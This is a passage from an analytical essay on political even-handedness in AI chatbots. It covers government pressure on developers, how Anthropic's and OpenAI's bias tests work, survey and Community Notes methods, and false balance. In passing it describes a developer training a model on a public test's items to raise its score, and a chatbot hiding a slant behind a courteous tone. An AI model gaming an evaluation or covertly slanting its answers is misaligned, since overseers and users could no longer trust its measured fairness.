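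OpenAI reported a smaller improvement in October 2025, saying that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors on its own test. It had released GPT-5 in early August, about two weeks after Trump's order, so most of the training must have been finished before the order. The company could still have been responding to earlier complaints or anticipating what the new administration would want. Among the five companies' models in PARETO, the later GPT-5.4 had the widest gap between liberal and conservative approval, so OpenAI does not seem to have overcorrected either.

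Anthropic's case is harder to judge because it published a test of its models soon after David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, publicly accused the company of liberal bias. In October 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found Anthropic's main model less biased than most rivals. Anthropic published its own test about three weeks later. The accusation plausibly influenced the timing, since it gave the company a motive to release favourable results.

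Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, a year before Trump returned to office and long before Sacks's attack. This is good evidence against the claim that the administration made Anthropic adopt the policy. It is weaker evidence that complaints played no part, because conservatives had been accusing chatbots of bias since shortly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Anthropic could also have kept the same goal but later changed how it trained the model or which faults it looked for.

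Even if Anthropic published the test to defend itself, publishing it was a better response to pressure than Facebook's firing of its Trending Topics team, because critics could examine the test and run it themselves. A critic who suspects the company's motives can look for faults in the test, such as questions that suit Claude, without having to settle what those motives were.

### Have the models themselves moved?

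Almost a year after Trump's order, The Washington Post found that every chatbot it tested leaned left, including Grok (Schorr, 2026, *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*). The Post's 30-word limit exaggerated the slant, but the PARETO survey also found that liberals preferred most models' default answers. If the companies had given in completely, we would expect at least some major models to lean right by now.

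This doesn't rule out that some companies partly gave in to political pressure. A developer that feared the government could move its model from well left of the midpoint to slightly left of it, and a single test would still classify the model as left-leaning. The same movement could also be an honest correction. Andrew Hall's two surveys don't settle the question, because the second covered fewer models and took place too soon after the order for most companies to have trained new ones.

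A better test would put the same questions to older and newer models from one developer and have people from both parties rate the answers without knowing which was which. Meta's Llama is a good candidate because anyone can download both its older and newer versions. Researchers would also need to compare it with models from a developer that cares less about the American government, such as the French company Mistral, since all models might be changing for technical reasons.

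Suppose, hypothetically, that liberals' average approval exceeded conservatives' by 0.15 for an older Llama and by 0.11 for a newer one, while the gap for Mistral fell from 0.15 to 0.14. About 0.01 of Llama's 0.04 narrowing would reflect the general trend, and the other 0.03 might be due to American pressure. The direction of the remaining gap would also matter. A fall from 0.15 to zero would look like a correction, but a fall to −0.05, with conservatives now more satisfied than liberals, would look like the umpires' overcorrection after an ejection.

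Timing alone is a poor guide to why a company changed its rules. The digital rights groups mistakenly cite Meta's relaxation of its rules on anti-LGBTQ speech as a sign that an FTC campaign against social media censorship had worked. Meta relaxed those rules in January 2025, the month before the FTC opened its censorship inquiry, so it could not have been giving in to that inquiry, though it may have been trying to please the incoming administration.

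### A loud faction and a powerful government

The people behind Trump's order, Markey's letters and QuitGPT differ greatly in what they can do, though much of the debate treats the three as rival complaints. QuitGPT's supporters can stop paying for ChatGPT. Markey can embarrass companies or propose laws, but as a single senator he cannot cancel a contract. Bailey could investigate, the FTC can sue, and the president can stop the whole federal government from using a company's products.

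A variation on the earlier model of complaints shows why this matters. Let *x* again be a chatbot's slant, from −1 (the left's ideal) to +1 (the right's ideal). Suppose a company loses business worth *kx*² as its chatbot moves away from the midpoint, because users on the neglected side leave. Suppose also that a conservative government threatens penalties worth *L*(1 − *x*), which shrink as the chatbot moves right. The company's total cost is

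*kx*² + *L*(1 − *x*)

which is lowest at *x* = *L*/(2*k*). If *k* is 1 and *L* is 0.4, the company will choose a slant of +0.2.

In the earlier model, the left could undo the right's gain by complaining as readily, but complaints do not appear in this formula. The left would instead have to take away more business, get a court to block the penalties, or win an election. If a left-wing government then made the same threat in the other direction, the company would choose −0.2, and the chatbot's answers would change with the presidency. R Street warned about the same problem with later administrations. In this model, a threat can also work without the government carrying it out, because *L* is only what the company expects to lose.

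Anthropic's experience suggests that these threats are real. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". His administration also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and later temporarily barred foreigners from using two of its models. The digital rights groups attribute at least part of the feud to the company's perceived politics. But Trump also complained in his post that Anthropic was trying to force the military to obey its terms of service, so the dispute was also about who decides how the armed forces may use AI.

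Claude's answers do not explain this treatment. PARETO tested a Claude model from the same period and found that conservatives rated its default answers higher, on average, than those of the other four companies' models. Liberals liked Claude's answers only slightly more than conservatives did. A company watching these events could conclude that pleasing conservative users offers little protection and that pleasing the president matters more. Even-handed answers might keep the trust of ordinary people in both parties without protecting the developer from similar treatment.

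The groups contrast this with the treatment of Musk's xAI, which won a $200 million defence contract shortly after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The contract is weaker evidence of a double standard than the lack of any FTC action over Grok, because the Pentagon also gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts worth up to the same amount that summer. Officials evidently did not consider Anthropic too left-wing to hire in 2025.

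Some politicians in both parties want to limit this power. In June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act, which would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, altering or removing content in their systems' output. ("Jawboning" means using official speech to pressure private companies.) The government could still choose what it buys and prosecute a company that lies about its product. The act would protect companies from officials of either party, which neither Trump's order nor Markey's letters would do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation bases its objection to the FTC's AI policy proposal on a similarly general principle, that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

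The US government's own chatbot abruptly changed its political answers. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the assistant on America.gov launched on 29 September 2026 and at first contradicted Trump's false claim that he had won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections, though it still contradicted him on other subjects. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers while others got refusals.

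The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered, but nobody has established the cause. Officials might have decided that a service for finding federal information should avoid politics, or the system might have been unreliable from the start. Whatever the reason, refusing to name the winner is not even-handed, because Joe Biden won the election and a chatbot that withholds this fact avoids correcting one side while doing nothing comparable for the other.

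## Can even-handedness be measured in a way that complaints cannot move?

A company that doesn't want to reward complaining can judge its chatbot by a procedure it chose before the complaints arrived. It would then use complaints only to decide where to look for faults. Anthropic and OpenAI have AI models score their chatbots' answers. Stray and colleagues used a recruited sample of the public, and the social network X relies on volunteers who usually disagree with one another. Any of these methods can keep the number of complaints from affecting the result, but people who want a particular result can still influence it in other ways.

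### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic tests models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as a Democratic and a Republican view of healthcare. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. An AI grader scores the answers on three criteria. For even-handedness, it compares how deeply and helpfully the model engaged with each request and how strong its evidence was. It also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused to help.

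Ten thousand angry emails about immigration would not change the score, because every pair counts equally. But this also means a minor topic weighs as much as one that decides elections. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to topics prominent in public debate. That would make the score more relevant to users, but a party could then increase a topic's weight by campaigning on it.

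Anthropic's recent models score close to the maximum. In October 2026 the company reported 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives that model 98.3% without standing instructions, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. If each pair either passes or fails, failures fell from about 69 to 23. The improvement came from fairer treatment of requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user. Mythos 5.1 also refused 2.1% of the political requests, down from 5.1%.

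In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic tested Claude with its usual standing instructions, which told it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. This may have raised Claude's score relative to theirs, although Gemini still scored slightly higher.

A model can score near 100% for even-handedness and still have a slant, because it could write equally good essays for both sides on request but lean left when somebody asks an open question. Claude models were already scoring about 95% in 2025, yet liberals in the PARETO survey preferred a later Claude model's default answers. Anthropic's test also covers mainly American politics, and it includes only one reply to each request, so it would miss a slant that developed over a long conversation.

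A single percentage also doesn't show which side the failures hurt. Suppose two models have the same 5% failure rate on pairs, but the first fails only by giving conservatives worse answers, while the second's failures hurt each side equally often. Conservatives would have much better reason to distrust the first.

The choice of grader is a more obvious weakness, since a Claude model grades Claude and might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 grade some of the same answers. The two graders agreed about even-handedness on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

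The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic examined the disagreements and found that GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In these pairs, one answer merely described the issue as complex, or the case for one side was noticeably more persuasive. Claude's stricter judgment seems right in such cases, but it also lowered a competitor's score, and the explanation comes from Anthropic, which chose the grader.

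Agreement between AI graders can't rule out a bias they share. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and most of them lean left in their default answers, so two graders could both mistake a mildly left-leaning answer for a neutral one. To check for this, a company could ask Democrats and Republicans to grade a sample of the pairs without telling them which model wrote the answers.

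The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news outlet, ran a small test with a judge from outside Anthropic. It gave 36 pairs of mirror-image requests to two Claude models and two models from other companies. The judge rated the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. The result is encouraging but imprecise, because even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. When the outlet repeated some requests, it found stronger evidence of unequal treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than in the one Claude pair it retested.

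The developer is in the best position to manipulate a paired test. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the public repository for its test, contains the requests and the grading criteria. This lets outsiders rerun and criticise the test, but it also lets any company train a model on the same requests, which could raise the model's score without making it more even-handed.

To change a measure based on pairs of opposing requests, a political faction would have to influence which pairs are used. If one request asks for an essay arguing that voter ID laws are racist, its opposite could ask for an essay arguing that the laws are not racist, or that their opponents want to commit fraud. A model would probably resist the request alleging fraud more, so a faction that chose the wording could make a fair model look biased. But the faction would have to defend a specific pair of requests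 that anyone could inspect, which is harder than organising a large number of complaints.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI asks about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each. The versions range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one, with a neutral question in the middle. An AI grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased, and looks for five faults:

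- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one legitimate perspective over others when the user has not asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

Asking about the same topic in five ways can show whether a model handles one side's questions less objectively. OpenAI found that charged liberal questions made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did. Its October 2025 results, including the 30% improvement it reported for GPT-5, are now mainly of historical interest. The older GPT-4o and o3 models had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138.

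In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (Edwards, 2025), a technology journalist objects that OpenAI never defines bias and concentrates on how ChatGPT behaves, such as whether it seems to have opinions or feeds users' emotions. This fairly describes most of the list. A chatbot could avoid personal opinions and charged language and still mislead people through its choice of facts. The fourth fault does concern content, but a grader needs some idea of what balanced coverage would include to find it.

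OpenAI's staff defined objectivity for the grader by writing model answers, which they used to develop the grading instructions and check the grader's scores. If those answers leaned left, the grader could treat the same lean as objective. OpenAI acknowledges that even its model answers did not score zero for bias.

OpenAI also applied the test to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates the problem for people who ask political questions. If politics were as common on ChatGPT as in Anthropic's sample of American conversations, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.2% of the political ones. That is still very low compared with the slant that people and other AI graders have found in ChatGPT's answers, which suggests that OpenAI's grader counts only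 a narrower or more blatant kind of bias.

Stray and colleagues criticise company tests for being opaque and for not asking people to judge the answers. The first criticism applies better to OpenAI, which published simplified grading instructions, than to Anthropic, which released its full set of requests. The second applies to both. A company could use an AI grader to look for unequal treatment after every update, but it would need to ask people to find out whether the two sides consider the answers fair.

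### Ratings from a recruited sample

A survey like PARETO avoids the problem of counting complaints. Each side's score is an average of its survey ratings, so a side gains nothing by sending a company more complaints, even if a campaign group organizes a million of them.

But people in the sample could still exaggerate. If those on one side rated every answer lower than they really thought it deserved, the point of maximum equal approval would move toward the answer they prefer.

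The survey's averages can illustrate this. Conservatives gave the balanced answer 0.68 and the conservative answer 0.74. Liberals gave them 0.69 and 0.48. Let *t* be the distance from the balanced answer (*t* = 0) to the conservative one (*t* = 1), and suppose that approval changes in a straight line between them:

conservatives' approval = 0.68 + 0.06*t*

liberals' approval = 0.69 − 0.21*t*

The two are equal when 0.27*t* = 0.01, so *t* is about 0.04, which puts the equal-approval point about 4% of the way to the conservative answer.

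Now suppose conservatives mark every answer down by 0.10. This is what would happen if two in five of them chose a rating one step lower on the five-point scale than the one they honestly held. The balanced answer now gets 0.58 from conservatives, and the two sides' approval is equal when

0.58 + 0.06*t* = 0.69 − 0.21*t*

This gives 0.27*t* = 0.11, so *t* is about 0.41. Conservatives have moved the point from 4% to 41% of the way to the answer they prefer, although the answers have not changed.

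Liberals could do the same. If they marked every answer down by 0.10, the point would be 33% of the way from the balanced answer to the liberal one. The table shows the results, with approval measured by people's honest opinions.

| Who marks answers down by 0.10 | Equal-approval point | Conservatives' honest approval | Liberals' honest approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4% toward the conservative answer | 0.68 | 0.68 |
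| Conservatives | 41% toward the conservative answer | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Liberals | 33% toward the liberal answer | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Both | 4% toward the conservative answer | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Exaggeration hurts the other side much more than it helps the side that exaggerates. When conservatives exaggerate, their honest approval rises by about 0.02 and liberals' falls by about 0.08. If both sides exaggerate equally, the point returns to where it started, but everyone seems less satisfied. The same happens in the earlier model of complaints when both sides complain more.

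This is an illustration, not a finding about PARETO's participants. Nobody tested answers 4% or 41% of the way between the two, and approval of such answers might not change in a straight line. But if a developer gave the conservative answer to a random 41% of users and the balanced answer to everyone else, average approval would fall exactly on the line.

A developer could guard against this kind of exaggeration by equalising what each side gives up instead of equalising approval. By this rule PARETO's balanced answer is exactly right, since each side rated it 0.06 lower than an answer arguing that side's case. If conservatives marked every answer down by 0.10, their difference would still be 0.06, so the result would not change.

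They could defeat this rule by marking down the balanced answer while rating the conservative answer honestly. If they marked it down by 0.10, they would appear to lose 0.16, and the point of equal loss would move 27% of the way toward the conservative answer. Participants who read only one answer could still do this, since most people can tell whether an essay takes their side.

Organising such a campaign would be difficult, because a party can't easily control who takes part in a paid survey. Sincere changes of opinion are a more likely problem. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment showed that accusations of bias can lower people's trust in a chatbot whose instructions have not changed. A politician who convinced conservatives that all AI was biased against them could lower the ratings they give a chatbot without asking anybody to exaggerate, and the company would then move its chatbot to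 the right.

A company could detect a change in how people rate answers by including some of the same answers in every survey. If conservatives' approval of an unchanged answer fell from 0.68 to 0.58 in a year, the text could not be the cause. The company could not tell whether people were exaggerating or had become more suspicious, but it would know not to attribute a fall in approval of its latest model entirely to increased bias.

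### Agreement across the divide

On X, Community Notes lets volunteers propose corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's proposals. X shows a note to everyone only if volunteers who usually disagree rate it helpful. It infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, rather than asking which party they support.

According to X's published description of the method, the basic model predicts the rating that volunteer *u* gives to note *n* as

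*μ* + *i*(*u*) + *i*(*n*) + *f*(*u*) × *f*(*n*)

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*(*u*) reflects how generously the volunteer rates notes in general. The volunteer's viewpoint is *f*(*u*), and *f*(*n*) is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. The term *i*(*n*) is the note's helpfulness after the model has allowed for everyone's viewpoint. X generally shows the note only if *i*(*n*) is at least 0.40.

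Suppose half of the possible viewpoints are at −1 and half at +1, *μ* is 0.4, and all volunteers are equally generous. Volunteers at −1 give a note an average of 0.9, and those at +1 give it 0.1. The model explains the disagreement by setting *f*(*n*) to −0.4, which leaves *i*(*n*) at only 0.1. If 90 of the note's 100 raters came from the side that liked it, its simple average would be an impressive 0.82, but *i*(*n*) would still be 0.1. A second note that both sides rated 0.85 would have an *i*(*n*) of 0.45, and X would show it. (The actual system also penalises large values, so its numbers would differ somewhat.)

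Having many supporters therefore does little to raise a note's score unless some of them usually disagree with the others. The model also corrects for people who mark everything down, giving them a low *i*(*u*) instead of lowering every note's score. A developer could make a similar correction to survey ratings. But if every answer in the survey was slanted against conservatives, their low ratings would be justified, and the correction would hide the slant.

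A group of conservatives could manipulate this system by opening accounts, rating notes as liberals do for several months, and then rating a conservative note as helpful, so that it seemed to have support from both sides. Blocking a note is much easier. If one side rejects every correction of its own politicians, those notes will not get enough agreement, however accurate they are. Most proposed notes never appear, although many fail for less political reasons.

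Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans social media posts with different kinds of fact-check. People on both the left and the right considered Community Notes more trustworthy than simple labels calling a post misleading. This seemed to be mainly because the notes explained what was wrong, not because people trusted volunteers more than experts. A developer might therefore gain more trust by explaining its chatbot's answers than by telling users that a politically mixed crowd had approved them.

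Even a procedure that requires agreement between opponents can produce very unequal results. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and found no large surplus of Republicans on X that could explain the difference. A note needs support from people with different viewpoints, so liberal fact-checkers could not have imposed this result, and conservatives would find it harder to dismiss than a similar finding based on experts' judgments.

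Some bias is still possible because volunteers choose which posts to write notes about. If they looked more closely at Republican posts, they would find more errors there even if both parties made errors equally often. X's formula determines which proposed notes appear, not how closely volunteers examine each party's posts.

Stray and colleagues hope that ratings from opposing sides could also make AI answers more accurate. They expect people to object to weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other, and they cite a 2025 paper by Martel and colleagues on how political motives can help crowdsourced fact-checking. The comparison with fact-checking is imperfect because many people can rate a note on a public post, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. A developer would have to show the same answers to many people and hope the results applied to private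 conversations.

### Fixing the rules in advance

All these methods leave the developer to decide such things as which questions to ask and how large a gap to tolerate. Interest groups could shift their pressure to those decisions. A developer can make this harder by publishing its criteria before it knows which side they will favour.

The gaps in PARETO show why it matters when a company sets its limit. Liberals' average approval of default answers exceeded conservatives' by between 0.01 (Grok) and 0.12 (GPT). If companies had agreed to correct any gap above 0.05, four of the five would have had to change their models. With a limit of 0.08, only Llama and GPT would have needed correction. Either limit might be reasonable, but a company that chose after seeing the results could pick the one that excused its own model.

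Stray and colleagues defend equal approval using Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society. Publishing the criteria early applies the same idea to a developer, which can't be sure whether a rule will require it to move its next model left or right. The protection is only partial, because a developer that knows its models have always leaned left can guess which way a new rule will move them.

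The criteria should also cover which views count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest a statistical method that groups people by their opinions. If a company surveyed *n* people and planned to describe *k* positions, every group of at least *n*/*k* people with sufficiently similar views would get fair representation. With 1,000 people and four positions, the threshold would be 250 people. How often a group complained would not affect whether it qualified. The company would still have to choose *k*, and a higher number would admit smaller groups.

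Outside auditors could make it harder for a developer to train its model to pass the test. The developer would publish the method and some sample requests, while the auditors kept the rest secret and replaced them regularly. They should test the product people use as well as the underlying model, because standing instructions can noticeably change how even-handed a chatbot is. Auditors would have political opinions too, so a team should include people from both parties and grade answers without knowing which model wrote them. It would also help if the developer could not dismiss auditors for an unwelcome result. Current federal purchasing rules do not require anything like this, since agencies may buy a model without asking for its bias test results.

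A developer should also explain each change to its chatbot or its test. Anthropic did this in November 2025, when it published a dated note correcting a result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 28% to 35%. In its September 2026 system card, however, it attributed changes in older models' scores only to "routine evaluation updates". These updates may well have been improvements, but readers can't judge them without knowing what changed. Anthropic did report new scores for the older models alongside Mythos 5.1's, so comparisons within that document are more useful than comparisons with earlier documents.

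A fuller explanation of a change to a chatbot would include the evidence that prompted it, its effect on both sides' ratings, and whether a government or large customer had asked for it. A company might leave out such a request to avoid embarrassment or further threats. But if it had already published its criteria and test results, outsiders could still see that it had changed a chatbot that already met those criteria, and ask why.

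## Is being trusted a good enough reason to be even-handed?

The argument from trust could still fail even if a company measured its chatbot well, resisted the loudest complaints and won the trust of both parties. Premise 4 requires the benefits that depend on this trust to outweigh the harm of the chatbot's remaining slant. Some critics also object to the form of the argument, because it treats fairness as a means of being trusted.

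Premise 4 looks hard to satisfy because wide trust exposes more people to a chatbot's slant. But wide trust also spreads the benefits. Suppose that each person who relies on the chatbot gains *g* on average from its accurate answers and loses *d* from its slant and mistakes. If *n* people rely on it, the total effect is

*n*(*g* − *d*)

More users make a good chatbot more valuable and a bad one more harmful, but they don't change which of the two it is.

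For factual questions, He and colleagues' fact-checking experiments allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be for people to benefit from relying on it. In the first experiment, correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines about as much as wrong verdicts lowered it. For false headlines, wrong verdicts raised trust by 0.45 points, a little more than half as much as correct verdicts lowered it. If inconclusive verdicts are ignored, people who rely on the chatbot are better off on average when it is right about more than 51% of true headlines and 37% of false ones. The chatbots in the experiments were right 80 to 91% of the time.

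Slant is worse than random error because mistakes that all favour one party add up instead of cancelling out. The harm may grow faster than the number of users, since a small slant in a system that most voters relied on could decide a close election. Premise 4 is therefore easier to defend if there are several broadly trusted systems than if there is only one.

An even-handed AI should also be compared with the sources people would otherwise use, which aren't neutral either. Someone who would otherwise use a partisan chatbot would probably get less slant overall from an even-handed one.

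### Trust and trustworthiness

Neither *g* nor *d* measures how fair the chatbot seems. A company with strong political views could therefore win trust with a courteous tone and two tidy paragraphs, while giving one side slightly weaker arguments. If trust were all that mattered, the argument from trust would support this deception as long as nobody noticed.

People sometimes trust answers for bad reasons. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, describe a 2026 study in which Stanford researchers gave people flattering AI advice about conflicts with others. Participants found the flattering answers more trustworthy and were more likely to return to the AI that gave them. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. The study was not about politics, but a company that wanted to keep partisan users would face the same temptation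 to flatter them.

The best reply is that only warranted trust counts. In *What ought we do?*, a Holberg Prize interview, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says that "trustworthiness is more important than trust." She argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well, and that misplaced trust is valuable mainly to those who want to deceive them. We can't learn from opinion polls whether trust is well placed, because polls record attitudes, and people often misjudge who is trustworthy. She compares inferring trustworthiness from trust to an advertisement claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong. PARETO's ratings have the same limitation.

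This reply keeps the argument instrumental. The benefits in premise 2, such as corrected mistakes and a common set of facts, come from relying on a source that is mostly right. A voter who trusts a secretly slanted chatbot may only become more confident in an error. Askell and Carlsmith also want trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it. They treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was trying to influence someone, or would expect the person to be upset on finding out, which is clearly the case with a hidden slant.

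The reply therefore succeeds against hidden slant, but it makes premise 3 harder to prove. Most of the evidence that even-handedness earns trust comes from people's ratings, so a developer needs separate evidence that the trust is deserved, and users need some way to judge that evidence. O'Neill thinks audits and similar checks should both encourage trustworthy conduct and help non-experts decide whom to trust, and that many do neither. She warns in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) that organisations choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure, and then work to improve the indicators. Schools, for example, have a reason to choose easier exams. An AI company could likewise train its model to do well on its own test of even-handedness.

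Wimmer and colleagues raise a related problem. Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced professional, but people trust professionals partly because a client can sue them or a regulator can take away their licence, and nobody can do either to a chatbot. But the company that makes it can lose customers and lawsuits, so the company has to be held accountable. Even good accountability will leave some uncertainty. O'Neill points out that people need trust because guarantees are never complete, so a developer owes users good evidence of fairness rather than proof.

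### When one side rejects a fact

People may distrust a chatbot that deserves their trust. If a faction will trust only a chatbot that repeats the faction's errors, a company that needs everyone's trust has a reason to make its chatbot repeat them.

The 2020 presidential election is a good test. Joe Biden won, courts rejected attempts to overturn the result, and recounts in close states such as Georgia confirmed it, but many Republicans still believe Donald Trump won. Their confidence in elections also seems to depend on who wins. According to NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results, but most GOP voters doubt they* (2026), more than 80% of Republicans had confidence in the vote count after Trump's 2024 victory, but after their party's losses in the 2026 midterms, only 52% trusted that officials had counted the votes accurately. Rasmussen Reports' *Election Integrity* found that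 most Republicans suspected cheating had affected the midterms, while most voters overall did not.

Before the midterms, by contrast, Raderstorf and Kaplan (2026) reported in *NEW POLL*, a newsletter opposed to Trump's claims about rigged elections, that he had failed to convince even a plurality of Republicans that there would be fraud. The polls asked different questions, so wording may explain part of the apparent change. But a chatbot that tried to match Republicans' confidence would have had to call vote counting reliable in 2024 and doubtful in 2026.

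Suppose a user asks who won in 2020, and a developer tests four answers. The approval scores are invented.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump won | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| The result is disputed, with a paragraph for each side | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Biden won, and only fools doubt it | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Biden won, with an explanation of how officials checked the count | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

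None of these four answers is more popular than another with both sides, so all four are on the Pareto frontier. The second has the smallest gap in approval between the sides, and a developer who looked only for maximum equal approval would choose it. But it misleads readers, because it presents a settled question as open.

Stray and colleagues did not test their rule on a case like this, and they acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth. Still, they hope that raters would punish misleading arguments on factual matters too, a hypothesis they leave for future work. If they are right, Democrats would mark down the second answer enough to erase its advantage.

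Experiments on false balance, the practice of giving a fringe view the same prominence as a well-supported one, are a reason to doubt that trust is enough. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed 393 Americans how a panel of leading economists had responded to statements about the economy. For example, 93% of the panel agreed, and 2% disagreed, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side, on the same screen as the exact percentages. They still perceived less agreement among the experts than the other participants did on statements that nearly all of the panel supported, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

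The effect was modest, and Koehler measured what people thought about the experts, not what they believed themselves. Other studies have found similar effects on controversial subjects. In three experiments on climate change, Megan Imundo and David Rapp found that people perceived less consensus among experts after reading a contrarian's view, even when they read the mainstream view beside it. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people believed a scientific claim slightly less when the person who disputed it had relevant expertise.

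People may not notice these effects in themselves. ANU's *‘Fuel to the fire’* describes research in which claims sceptical of climate science seemed truer to people who had seen them before. This held even for people who were very concerned about climate change, and even when they could identify which side a claim supported. PARETO's participants also rated an answer that argued only their own side about as fair as one that argued both. Raters may well penalise a crude lie but seem less likely to penalise an answer that misleads by giving a weak view too much space.

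A safer method is to settle accuracy first and seek trust only among the answers that remain. If the developer discards the first two answers in the table, the two that correctly name Biden are left. Of these, the one that explains how officials checked the count has the smaller gap, and Republicans approve of it by 0.15 more than of the insulting one. They still approve of it by 0.10 less than of the misleading answer, and a developer who uses this method has to accept that loss.

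Journalists have a similar rule. Koehler quotes the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR, which says "Our goal is not to please those whom we report on". Under the handbook, reporters should acknowledge when the evidence weighs heavily on one side. The general approach is to give each position as much weight as the evidence supports, as Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) describe in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*.

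A chatbot can do this and still tell users what dissenters think. In Imundo and Rapp's experiments, participants who read a statement about the weight of evidence after the contrarian's view did not perceive less consensus. "If you can remind people about the consensus view, they take that up," Rapp told Northwestern University (2022). *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* found that information about the scientific consensus protected people from the influence of falsely balanced articles, as did an explanation of how such coverage can mislead. Koehler's result suggests that a table of figures may not be enough, so the chatbot should state plainly which view the evidence supports and give that view more space.

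Critics of neutrality will ask who decides what counts as established. Stray and colleagues suspect that most factual disputes are about which sources to believe and how to interpret them. This is a good reason to apply the rule narrowly. Election officials can recount ballots, but no similar procedure can settle whether immigration is good for a country. For claims that fall between these two, a developer could use politically balanced panels, as Mosleh and colleagues did when they had laypeople from both parties rate news sites.

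The reply works with that limit, but the limit reduces what the argument from trust can justify. Trust can still guide an answer's tone, explanation and treatment of values, but it is not a reason to change an established fact.

### Equal treatment of unequal sides

Even an accurate answer can be unfair if it treats a strong side and a weak side alike. Stray and colleagues take this objection from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who argued in a 2020 article on the First Amendment that a right that once protected dissenters had become mainly a weapon of the powerful. The objection is that formal equality between unequal groups preserves the inequality. In a dispute over eviction rules, for example, a chatbot that gives landlords and tenants a paragraph each does nothing to offset the advantage landlords have from their lawyers and lobbyists.

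Stray and colleagues reply that their rule helps minorities, which often have less power. Each side's average approval counts equally, however many people are on that side. If 20% of the public holds one position and 80% the other, each person in the smaller group has four times the influence of each person in the larger group.

However, a minority position does not always belong to a weak group. Landlords are outnumbered by tenants, and billionaires who oppose a tax on billionaires are a small minority too. The rule can also overlook weak groups within a side. If a disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of the people who support a policy, it has only a tenth of the weight in that side's average. On deportation, a paid survey probably includes almost none of the immigrants with the most to lose. The rule therefore protects unpopular opinions better than it protects vulnerable people.

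Another reply is that openly favouring one side, even the weaker one, would drive the other away and make every other dispute harder to resolve. This reply assumes that a shared source is valuable, so it won't persuade someone who thinks such a source mainly makes the powerful comfortable. But weak groups often need a wide audience more than strong ones do. A landlords' association can buy advertising, whereas tenants depend more on strangers believing them. The result from He and colleagues on unwelcome true headlines suggests that people who sympathise with landlords would be more willing to believe a report of illegal evictions if it did not come from a chatbot built for tenants.

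Equal help with individual tasks can also reduce inequality. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer gains more from a well-argued letter than a landlord who has a lawyer. This benefit depends on both having access to equally good models.

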